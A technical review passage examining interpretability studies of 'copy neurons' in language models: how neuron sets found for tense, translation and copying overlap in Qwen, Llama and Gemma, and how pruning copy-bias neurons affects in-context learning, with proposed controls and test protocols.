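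The count also doesn't account for direction. A neuron counts as shared even if DSI raises its value for one task and lowers it for the other. If the 23 neurons do the same job in both tasks, the two searches should mostly change their values in the same direction.

### Neurons that turn up in most sets

Another model, Gemma 2 9B, has something like this pool. In the October version of their paper, Ernst and colleagues steered the model towards various concepts by changing a set of 256 attention-output neurons for each. They then compared the sets for 150 text concepts on which the steering had worked well, ranging from grammatical patterns to meanings and styles of address. The same 81 neurons each appear in more than 80 per cent of these sets, so they make up at least a quarter of a set on average. Two sets of 256 chosen at random from the model's 172,032 candidate neurons would typically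 share none or one.

Ernst and colleagues suggest that the recurring neurons support shared processes that coordinate how the model expresses a concept. The neurons may instead recur because of how the comparisons were set up. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples for every concept, while the negative examples are model outputs without intervention, so every comparison may partly reflect a difference between writers. In the case studies, the searches for tense, translation and copying all compare ten worked examples with none, so neurons that promote short, direct answers could appear in all three sets.

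We can't assume that the figure of 81 applies to Qwen or Llama, because the sets for Gemma were larger and the task was to write whole responses instead of single words. But other models and tasks show the same pattern. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selects the most influential 0.5 per cent of neurons for each of seven tasks. The probability that a given neuron would be selected for all seven by chance is about 8 in 10¹⁷, yet in two Gemma models at least 5 per cent of the selected neurons are shared across tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the neurons selected for one task have almost no overlap with those for the others, so universal neurons aren't inevitable.

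To find task-specific neurons, the same study removes those that all seven tasks share. Suppressing a task's top neurons then lowers accuracy on that task and leaves the others largely unaffected. Ernst and colleagues subtract only the neurons a task shares with copying, a much weaker filter. A similar subtraction mostly failed for Li and Subramani.

Overlap can be informative even when some neurons appear in every set. Ernst and colleagues grouped the 150 concepts by how many neurons their sets share. This placed 135 of them in 26 clusters, most of which contain concepts with related meanings. So overlap above the common level seems to track how closely two behaviours are related.

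A task that needs no copying would therefore be a better baseline than chance. Ernst and colleagues' sentiment task would work, because the answer is always "positive" or "negative". The name "copy neurons" would be misleading if 20 of Qwen's 23 shared neurons also appeared in a sentiment set of 2,048 neurons, but much better supported if only two or three did.

### A model that already copies

Llama 3.2 3B repeats the query word 63 per cent of the time without any intervention. This makes it hard to tell whether a set of neurons causes copying, because even a set that has no effect on the model would score 63 per cent. An intervention can add at most 37 percentage points, so the share of failures it repairs is a more useful figure than the raw score. For example, a set that raised copying to 90 per cent would repair about 73 per cent of the failures.

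Default copying may also affect which neurons the search finds. Ten examples of copying don't change what Llama answers for most words, since it would have repeated those words anyway. The shifts DSI measures could therefore reflect the layout of the prompt, or the model's increased confidence, more than copying.

The case study on tense is probably less vulnerable to this problem. Without an intervention, Qwen gets only 3 per cent of answers right on the extractive tasks, while Llama gets 28 per cent. Qwen therefore seems to answer with words from the prompt less often by default, so if neurons make it copy, they have more clearly changed its behaviour. For Llama, it would help to measure copying when the sentiment neurons are active. If the sentiment neurons and the supposed copy neurons had the same effect on it, both sets might simply make the model answer at once.

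### Two parts that work only together

When Ernst and colleagues activated only the nine task-specific neurons in Qwen, the model gave the right past-tense form for 37 per cent of verbs. It did so for 3 per cent with only the 23 copy neurons, and for 85 per cent with all 32. The two separate results add up to 40 per cent, so the other 45 points appear only when both groups are active.

The gap is too large to be sampling error. With 147 test verbs, the 95 per cent intervals run from about 30 to 45 per cent for the specific set, 1 to 7 per cent for the copy set, and 78 to 90 per cent for both together. (These are calculations from the published scores. They cover the choice of test verbs but not the luck of the search.)

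The carry-then-change hypothesis predicts this result. Putting a verb in the past tense requires both the verb and the change of form, and either one alone is of little use. The result counts against the view that the nine neurons are the tense mechanism and the other 23 a removable side effect, because most of the set's success depends on those 23.

Accuracy can produce the same pattern without any special cooperation between the parts. Suppose "published" trails "publish" by 5 logits, and each part adds 3 to its relative score. Either part alone leaves it 2 behind, and both together put it 1 ahead. Accuracy on this verb jumps from zero to 100 per cent, although the effects on the logits simply add up. To check for a real interaction, researchers could measure the margin $M$ between the two logits under all four conditions:

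$$I = M_{both} - M_{copy} - M_{specific} + M_{none}.$$

In the example, $I = 1 - (-2) - (-2) + (-5) = 0$. A clearly positive $I$ would show that one part makes the other more effective, as happened in the toy network, where two interventions together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

The intervention strengths matter too. DSI chose them for 32 neurons acting together, so a subset used alone may be too weak. Perhaps the nine specific neurons could reach 85 per cent if the optimiser retuned their strengths without the others. In that case, the copy neurons would only have made the intervention stronger, without contributing anything more specific.

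However, the smaller group does far more for tense than the larger one, which is hard to explain if only the total force counts. Dividing the neurons at random would test this properly. There are about 28 million ways to divide 32 neurons into groups of 9 and 23, and a few hundred of them would be enough. If a random group of nine typically scores about 37 per cent on tense, the division into copy and task-specific neurons explains nothing. If it typically scores 10 per cent, the nine neurons that Ernst and colleagues isolated are involved in tense.

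The same control would help explain the looping replies. In ordinary conversation, Qwen tends to repeat itself when the copy neurons are active, but writes fairly fluently when only the specific ones are. The repetition may be copying, or it may come from too strong an intervention, since changing 23 neurons can easily do more damage than changing nine. Pushing other groups of 23 neurons equally hard would show whether the loops have anything to do with copying.

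### A translation set that hardly ever copies

Activating Llama's copy neurons doesn't force it to copy. Its full translation set contains all 11 copy neurons, but with this set active the model repeats the query word only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without intervention.

The most charitable explanation is that these neurons help bring the word to the output without determining its form. The intervention can't supply the word itself, but it could cause other parts of the model to retrieve it. The five specific neurons would then cause the model to express it in French. This fits the earlier evidence that concept induction heads pass on a meaning that the model can express in various languages.

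Two other explanations are possible. The five French neurons might suppress the English word while other neurons produce the French one, much as Körner and colleagues' finished model counteracts copying. Or the 11 neurons might only make Llama answer immediately. On their own, they would then lead it to give its default answer, which is usually the query word, and together with the five French neurons they would lead it to give a translation.

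A neuron can also have different effects in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that the task may change which facts a shared attention head responds to and how its output affects later parts of the model. So the same 11 neurons could help one process when the model copies and another when it translates.

The logits could help separate these explanations. Suppose researchers activate only the 11 copy neurons and give Llama the word "dog". If the neurons add a meaning, the logits of "dog", "hound" and the French "chien" should all rise. If they strengthen token copying, "dog" should rise much more than its synonyms or translations. If they only trigger a quick answer, the logits of unrelated short answers such as "yes" should rise as well. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the top-ranked token.

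### Words that can't show a change of tense

The copying task uses the English words from the translation task. Ernst and colleagues give the example "loved", which is already in the past tense. If an intervention makes Qwen put every verb in the past tense, the correct response to "loved" is still "loved", and the copying test counts that as a copy. Nouns have no past tense, so returning them unchanged also counts as a copy. The tense neurons may therefore seem to cause copying when they are causing a tense change that leaves these words the same.

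*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) reports that the translation dataset prepared by Todd and colleagues has 4,698 pairs, such as "circle" and "cercle", while the tense dataset has 293 verbs. The copying test can also err in the other direction. "Circle" is also a verb, and if the model answered "circled", the test would count a successful change of tense as a failure to copy.

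Testing both behaviours on the same present-tense verbs solves this problem. For the verb "publish", the answer "publish" counts as copying and "published" counts as changing the tense, so one answer can't count as both. The test has to exclude verbs such as "cut", whose past tense is the same as the present.

Translation has nearly the opposite problem because it uses the same word list as copying. The zero-shot prompts for translating and copying "loved" are identical, and only the target answer differs, so neurons that respond to these particular words might end up in both sets. The verbs in the tense study come from a separate list, yet copy neurons make up about the same share of the set, 72 per cent compared with 69 per cent for translation. The models are different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it makes it unlikely that shared words account for most of the overlap.

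Both case studies score only the first token of each answer, which hides the change of tense whenever the tokenizer splits off the ending. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) avoids this by using only single-token answers that can be identified from their first token under the Llama, Gemma and Mistral tokenizers. This leaves 60 to 95 pairs per task and favours common words. A better option is to let the model finish its answer and compare the whole word, which also catches answers that start correctly and then go wrong.

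### Where the list of copy neurons stops

A copying set of 2,048 neurons is 64 times the size of the tense set. But 64 neurons are enough for Qwen to reach 98 per cent on the extractive tasks, so most of the 2,048 probably contribute little to copying. A neuron ranked near the bottom of the list gets the same label as one the model can hardly copy without.

A long list makes the task-specific label stricter, because a neuron missing from a list of 2,048 is less likely to be important for copying. But a long list may also include neurons that have little to do with copying, while a short one may leave real copy neurons in the task-specific set. Repeating the split with copying sets of 32 and 256 neurons would help. At those sizes, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.007 and 0.06 neurons. If most of the 23 were in these smaller sets, they would be central to copying as DSI finds it.

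A neuron may also be left off the list by chance. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for the circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five words, a sixth that the model must later predict, ten distracting words, and then the first five again. They varied how common the words were and ran every search three times, which produced 75 circuits. These circuits consist of connections between heads and MLP blocks, whereas DSI's units are neurons.

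Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. Connections found only with rare words generally worked for common ones too, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that a difference in structure isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism.

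DSI may have similar freedom in its choice of neurons. If two neurons are interchangeable and DSI happens to pick one for copying and the other for tense, the second will look task-specific. Ernst and colleagues run each search ten times to avoid getting stuck with a poor solution, but this doesn't show how often each neuron recurs. One could repeat the whole search with different training words and keep only the neurons that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend for connections. One could also activate the supposedly task-specific neurons on the copying task to see whether they can stand in for copy neurons, which would mean they were mislabeled.

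### What changed in the October version

The October 2026 version of the paper changed the search objective and omitted the case studies from its main text. Its appendix still describes how to build the copying task, but neither its discussion nor its account of the method's limitations explains the omission.

The new objective could change the split. The July objective did not account for competing tokens, so a neuron that promotes every form of the verb would have scored well. Such a neuron is also useful for copying, so the July search may have put more copy neurons in the tense set than the task needs. The October objective penalises such a neuron for raising "publish", although the search may still select it and add others to lower "publish" again.

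The copy neurons can't all be padding, however, because including them raises accuracy on tense from 37 to 85 per cent. The sets of 23 and 11 come from an older version of the method, and the only way to find out how many of the 23 would remain is to repeat the split with the new objective.

### A protocol for testing the split

A better test would use one model for everything, preferably one that seldom copies by default. Researchers would run the October version of DSI on tense, translation and copying, and on two control tasks that need no copying, such as sentiment and addition. They should test copying with both present-tense verbs and nonsense strings, since a model can repeat ordinary words by passing on either their meaning or their tokens. They would build copying and control sets of 32, 256 and 2,048 neurons, repeat each search with several samples of training words, and keep the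 neurons that appear in most runs. All later tests should use words not used in the search.

The next step is to activate each part of each set on every task. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly restores 2,000 neurons found for one instruction-following task and measures the effect on all six tasks in its collection. Recovery is usually strongest on the task the neurons came from. The test of copy and task-specific neurons should also include each part with retuned strengths and random divisions of the full set.

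Random sets make a fair comparison only if they resemble the real ones. Sets drawn from all 147,456 neurons in Qwen would consist mostly of neurons that do nothing. A better test would draw random neurons from the same attention heads as the real sets and shift their values by similar amounts.

The evidence so far comes from switching neurons on, so the protocol also needs to test the effect of switching them off. On a 10-shot prompt, researchers can subtract the average amount that the examples add to each neuron, returning each one to roughly its zero-shot level. They would then sort the whole-word answers into correct forms, copies, wrong words in the right form, and everything else. The specificity gap would summarise the results by measuring how much more performance on a task drops when its own parts are removed than when another task's are.

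| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The supposed copy neurons also appear in the sentiment and addition sets | They probably respond to the examples' layout or prompt a quick answer |
| They appear in the set for copying verbs but not in the set for copying nonsense | They help pass on meanings more than tokens |
| Without them, the model gives wrong verbs in the past tense | They help carry the word, as their name implies |
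| Without the task-specific neurons, the model answers "publish" | These neurons help change the form |
| Removing either part harms addition as much as tense | The neurons are needed for something general |
| Activating a part works, but removing it has no effect | It can start the behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on it when it has examples |
| Random divisions of the set give similar scores | The split has no special meaning for the task |

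Small differences will be hard to detect because the dataset has only 293 verbs. Distinguishing 50 from 55 per cent accuracy with two separate groups of verbs would take about 1,600 in each. Testing every condition on the same verbs helps, because researchers can then count how many answers changed, but 293 is still a small sample.

A negative result also means little unless the method can detect a split that exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue means the model should copy the token that followed the query earlier in the prompt, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the circuit search then detected the difference. DSI could be tested the same way, on a model in which one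 group of attention heads is known to carry a word and another to change it.

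## Removing neurons that copy answers from the examples

Ernst and colleagues switch copying on, whereas Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) try to remove it in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*. They look for neurons that make a model copy, delete them, and check whether the model does better on other tasks. They want to stop the model from mistakenly repeating an answer that was correct for an earlier example.

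### The vowel-counting error

Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that is also the answer to one of the examples. In their main illustration, the prompt lists two words with their vowel counts, followed by a third word without one: "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →". The correct answer is 3, so a model that answers 2 or 5 has made a copying error.

A model can meet this definition without copying anything, because it may miscount and answer 2 or 5. The vowel counts in the data run from 1 to 8, so a model that picked one of the seven wrong numbers at random would give one of the two example answers 29 per cent of the time. With two examples, copying errors made up 50 per cent of Llama 3 8B's errors, and between 38 and 78 per cent for the nine models tested. These shares are above chance, but a fair number of the errors could still be miscounts. With a single example,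 Llama 3's share was 84 per cent, against 14 per cent by chance. But one example fits the rule "always answer 2" just as well as it fits counting vowels, so repeating the number is a reasonable guess.

### How the method scores and selects neurons

The neurons here are MLP units, whereas those in the translation and tense studies are attention-output coordinates. Ali and colleagues score the outputs of the first matrix in an MLP block, or of the gate matrix in Llama models. They prune a unit by setting its weights to zero, so that its output no longer depends on the text.

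They wrote 400 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each. The correct answer always differs from both example answers, so repeating either one is always wrong. From 300 of the prompts, they kept those on which the model made a copying error and used them to score the neurons. They used the other 100 to decide how many neurons to prune and where.

The score comes from integrated gradients, a method that moves a quantity gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up its effect along the way. Let $S$ be the set of example answers, $y^*$ the correct answer, and $P(y \mid z)$ the probability of answer $y$ when the neuron has the value $z$. For a neuron whose normal value on a prompt is $a$, the score is

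$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{y \in S} a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\Big|\,P(y \mid \alpha a) - P(y^* \mid \alpha a)\,\Big|\, d\alpha,$$

where the derivative is taken at the value $\alpha a$. Ali and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps. If only this one neuron changes along the path, the integral is just the gap between the two probabilities with the neuron at its normal value, minus the gap with the neuron at zero.

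Suppose that on the Octopus prompt, the probabilities of 5, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and that silencing one neuron changes them to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.35. The gap between 5 and 3 is 0.2 with the neuron and 0.05 without it, which adds 0.15 to the neuron's score. The gap between 2 and 3 is 0.2 with the neuron and 0.25 without it, which subtracts 0.05, so the total is 0.10. The second contribution has the wrong sign because the absolute value ignores which answer is ahead. The neuron makes the correct answer, 3, less likely relative to 2, which should raise its score. With signed differences, the contributions would be 0.25 and 0.05, for a total of 0.30.

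To combine scores across prompts, they rescale each neuron's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then average them. Read literally, this favours neurons with consistent scores over neurons with large ones. A neuron with scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0 averages 0.75 after rescaling, while one with scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 averages only 0.44. Rescaling nevertheless helps in practice. When OPT 350M was given one example of capitalising a letter, pruning raised its accuracy to 51 per cent with rescaled scores and 37 per cent without.

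Finally, they prune the top 1 per cent of units in one block, then the top 2 per cent, and so on up to 10 per cent. They repeat this for every block and keep the combination of block and percentage that does best on the 100 remaining prompts. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and therefore 120 combinations, so the best one may have scored well partly by chance. This can't inflate the main results, because those come from other tasks.

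For GPT-2 small, the selected neurons were 5 per cent of the first MLP block, or about 154 of its 3,072 units. The first block was also selected in two of the other seven transformers with a reported choice. An induction head needs information from an earlier layer, so none can come before the first MLP block. The units in that block therefore can't be responding to an induction head's output, and presumably change what later heads read.

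### Accuracy before and after pruning

Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models on 18 other tasks, with one to four examples in the prompt. The tasks include capitalizing letters, picking an item from a list, changing the form of a word, giving antonyms and recalling facts, but not translating between languages. The models include two versions of Mamba, an architecture with a running memory instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. The accuracies for these two come from the first version of the paper (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024).

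The table gives accuracy with four examples on two tasks. The model must change the query word to put a verb in the past tense, but it must reproduce part of the query to name the last item in a list of letters.

| Model | Pruned block (counting from 0) and share | Past tense | Last item in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0, 5% | 28% → 40% | 68% → 68% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 6, 7% | 36% → 54% | 83% → 80% |
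| Bloom 560M | 11, 8% | 58% → 67% | 72% → 83% |
| Bloom 1.1B | 0, 5% | 81% → 83% | 83% → 80% |
| OPT 125M | 5, 5% | 4% → 6% | 29% → 39% |
| OPT 350M | 0, 5% | 19% → 30% | 27% → 27% |
| OPT 1.3B | 14, 7% | 57% → 70% | 68% → 74% |
| OPT 2.7B | 19, 3% | 68% → 75% | 74% → 76% |
| Mamba 130M | 0, 8% | 51% → 57% | 93% → 93% |
| Mamba 370M | 0, 6% | 70% → 70% | 91% → 93% |

After pruning, accuracy on the past tense rose in all eight transformers, by 2 to 18 percentage points. One of the largest gains on any task was in OPT 1.3B, whose accuracy at changing capitals to lower-case letters rose from 24 to 83 per cent when it was given two examples.

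Pruning made some results slightly worse. The biggest loss in the transformers was 4 points, when GPT-2 Medium had to name the last item in a list after one example. OPT 350M lost 2 to 3 points on finding the smallest number in a list when it had two or more examples, and Bloom 560M lost up to 3 points on naming the continent of a place. On several factual tasks, pruning made little difference.

The benefit also shrinks as models improve. Across four tasks that change a word's form, including the past tense, pruning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 68 to 73 per cent with one example, but only from 89 to 90 per cent with four. Llama 3 8B is the largest model tested, and it is small by current standards.

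### Controls and side effects

Deleting neurons at random helped much less than targeted pruning. Given one example of capitalising a letter, GPT-2 small scored 24 per cent intact, 53 per cent after targeted pruning and 34 per cent after losing the same number of random neurons. The corresponding figures for OPT 350M were 24, 51 and 23 per cent. The researchers ran this control only on capital letters and antonyms, so we don't know how much random deletion would have changed the past-tense scores. This matters because random deletion alone raised GPT-2 small's capitalisation score by 10 points.

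Training on the vowel task did not help either. When Ali and colleagues fine-tuned three models on it, accuracy on the word-form tasks stayed the same or fell slightly, so the improvement doesn't come just from using the vowel data.

They also replaced vowel counting with two other search tasks, antonyms and matching a person to a language. Pruning the neurons found with these tasks again improved performance on the word-form tasks. With four examples, GPT-2 small rose from 36 to 42 per cent with the antonym search and to 43 per cent with the language search. This makes it less likely that the method depends on something peculiar to counting. Showing that all three searches find the same mechanism would also require comparing the neurons themselves, since deleting different neurons can have similar benefits.

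The errors are evidence that pruning specifically reduces copying. When Llama 3 8B counted objects in a sentence after four examples, pruning lowered the share of its mistakes that were copying errors from 24 to 15 per cent. After pruning, the related Llama 3.1 could still copy when a task required it. Its accuracy at finding and repeating information from long texts fell only from 98.4 to 98.2 per cent.

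Removing the neurons worsened ordinary text prediction most in Llama 3 8B, where perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 12 per cent. In the other models it rose by less than 2 per cent. Scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by at most 0.3 points in Llama 3, so the damage seems to be limited, but a 12 per cent rise in perplexity is large for a gain of one point in accuracy.

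### Better task vectors, or better use of them

A task vector is a summary of the task that a model forms from the examples. Like a function vector, it can make the model do the task on a query without examples. Researchers take it from the activations at one intermediate layer, at the end of a prompt with examples, instead of adding up the outputs of selected heads as they do for a function vector.

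Ali and colleagues compared task vectors before and after pruning. They tested OPT 2.7B and Bloom 560M on plurals and capital cities, and GPT-2 small and Bloom 1.1B on antonyms and the next letter of the alphabet. The vectors from the pruned models gave higher accuracy. Ali and colleagues suggest that the copying neurons had been interfering with the model's recognition of the task.

Pruning could plausibly improve the task vectors, but it can also affect how the model uses them. In OPT 2.7B, the pruned neurons were in block 19. A task vector read from an earlier layer would be identical with or without those neurons, so any improvement would have to come from later processing. Inserting vectors from the pruned model into the intact one would separate the two explanations. If accuracy still rose, pruning would have improved the vectors themselves.

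### Two kinds of copy neurons that have never met in a test

When Ali and colleagues delete one set of neurons, chosen using one artificial task, accuracy improves on many unrelated tasks. This is evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. The case studies on translation and tense lack such evidence from removing neurons, and Ernst and colleagues show mainly that a set of neurons can start a behaviour.

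The shared mechanism, however, repeats answers from the examples. The copy neurons in translation and tense change instead make the model reproduce the query word on prompts that contain no examples.

The vowel task was unlikely to find neurons that copy the query, except by chance. A model that repeated the query would answer "Octopus", which is neither an example answer nor the correct one, so it does not enter the score. The definition of a copying error also excludes repeated queries. If a model with past-tense examples answers "publish" for "publish", Ali and colleagues count it as an ordinary mistake. We therefore can't tell from a drop in copying errors whether the model repeats the query less often.

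The two sets can't share a neuron, because one consists of MLP units and the other of attention-output coordinates. They could still be parts of one mechanism, for example if the MLP units change what the attention heads read. Testing this would require interventions in a single model. Researchers could prune the units that repeat example answers and check whether Ernst and colleagues' copy neurons still make the model reproduce a query word. They could also switch off those copy neurons on prompts with examples and count how often the model repeats an answer from the examples.

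A search found no study that compares the two kinds of neurons. The closest was *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), which covers neurons behind repetitive text alongside induction heads. It cites earlier work in which the ability to copy declined almost steadily as researchers removed more heads, which suggests that copying is spread over many heads. If so, a model could lose a few hundred MLP units and still reproduce a query word.

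Without that comparison, we can't conclude from the pruning results that copy neurons hold back tense change, or from the tense results that pruning must harm it. The meaning of "copy bias" has also already begun to shift. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) reports that pruning about 16,000 parameters made a Qwen3 model follow the reasoning style of its examples more closely, and presents this as support for the theory of copy bias. But that model had been relying too little on its examples, while the models of Ali and colleagues rely on them too much.

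### When to remove copying and when to keep it

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models of a billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the prediction error on every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in that stretch of text. This removed most of the training pressure to develop induction heads. That model was 66 per cent less accurate than the other at continuing repeated random sequences. Ignoring the error on an equal number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no such effect in the first 5,000 training steps, the period they compared.

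They then gave both models prompts with five examples.

| Task | Ordinary model | Model with less incentive to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| French to English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| First of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, when no example has the correct answer | 2.7% | 36.8% |

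The past-tense result agrees with the pruning experiments, since both interventions helped. Spanish translation also improved, although both models translate poorly. The difference for French is too small to be statistically significant.

In sentiment tasks, copying an answer from the examples is often correct, because there are only a few possible answers and the right one has often appeared already. When Şahin and colleagues removed every example with the correct answer, the ordinary model almost always failed. A test that always excludes the correct answer from the examples, as the vowel task does, will therefore make copying look worse than it is in everyday use.

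The collapse on the first of three words is more surprising, because the model has to reproduce a word from the query and the training rule did not target isolated repetitions. Discouraging one form of copying during training seems to have weakened another. The models pruned by Ali and colleagues mostly kept their ability to pick items from a list, but they lost at most 8 per cent of the units in one block, after training had finished. Whether reducing repeated answers also damages query copying seems to depend on the method and its timing. The training results come mainly from one run of each model.

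A model's wrong answers are the best guide to whether to intervene. If a model has to put "publish" in the past tense and answers "walked", the answer to one of the examples, removing neurons that repeat example answers may help. A written instruction is worth trying first, since it takes less work and doesn't affect other uses of the model. On the word-form tasks with four examples, an instruction raised GPT-2 small's accuracy from 37 to 41 per cent, removing neurons raised it to 47, and the two together raised it to 50.

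If the model answers "publish" instead, it has found the right word but failed to change it. Removing the parts that carry the query word would probably make its answers worse. In Qwen2 0.5B, deleting copy heads pushed the correct verb far down the model's ranking. Strengthening the parts that change the word is more likely to help. Removing parts that carry meaning is also risky in translation, though a model can often translate without its token induction heads.

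Copying can also be essential in tasks that don't seem to involve it. According to *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), small models mostly produce their final answer to an arithmetic problem by copying a number from the reasoning they have just written. Removing their ability to copy could therefore make them answer incorrectly even when their reasoning is correct.

Suppressing a wrong copy also does not guarantee the right answer. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) examines prompts that state a false fact when the model knows the true one. Intervening at the last token made the model copy the false fact less often, but only intervening at the position of the false fact restored the true one. DSI's copy neurons are all at the last token, so anyone who switches them off should check both whether the model has stopped copying and what it answers instead.
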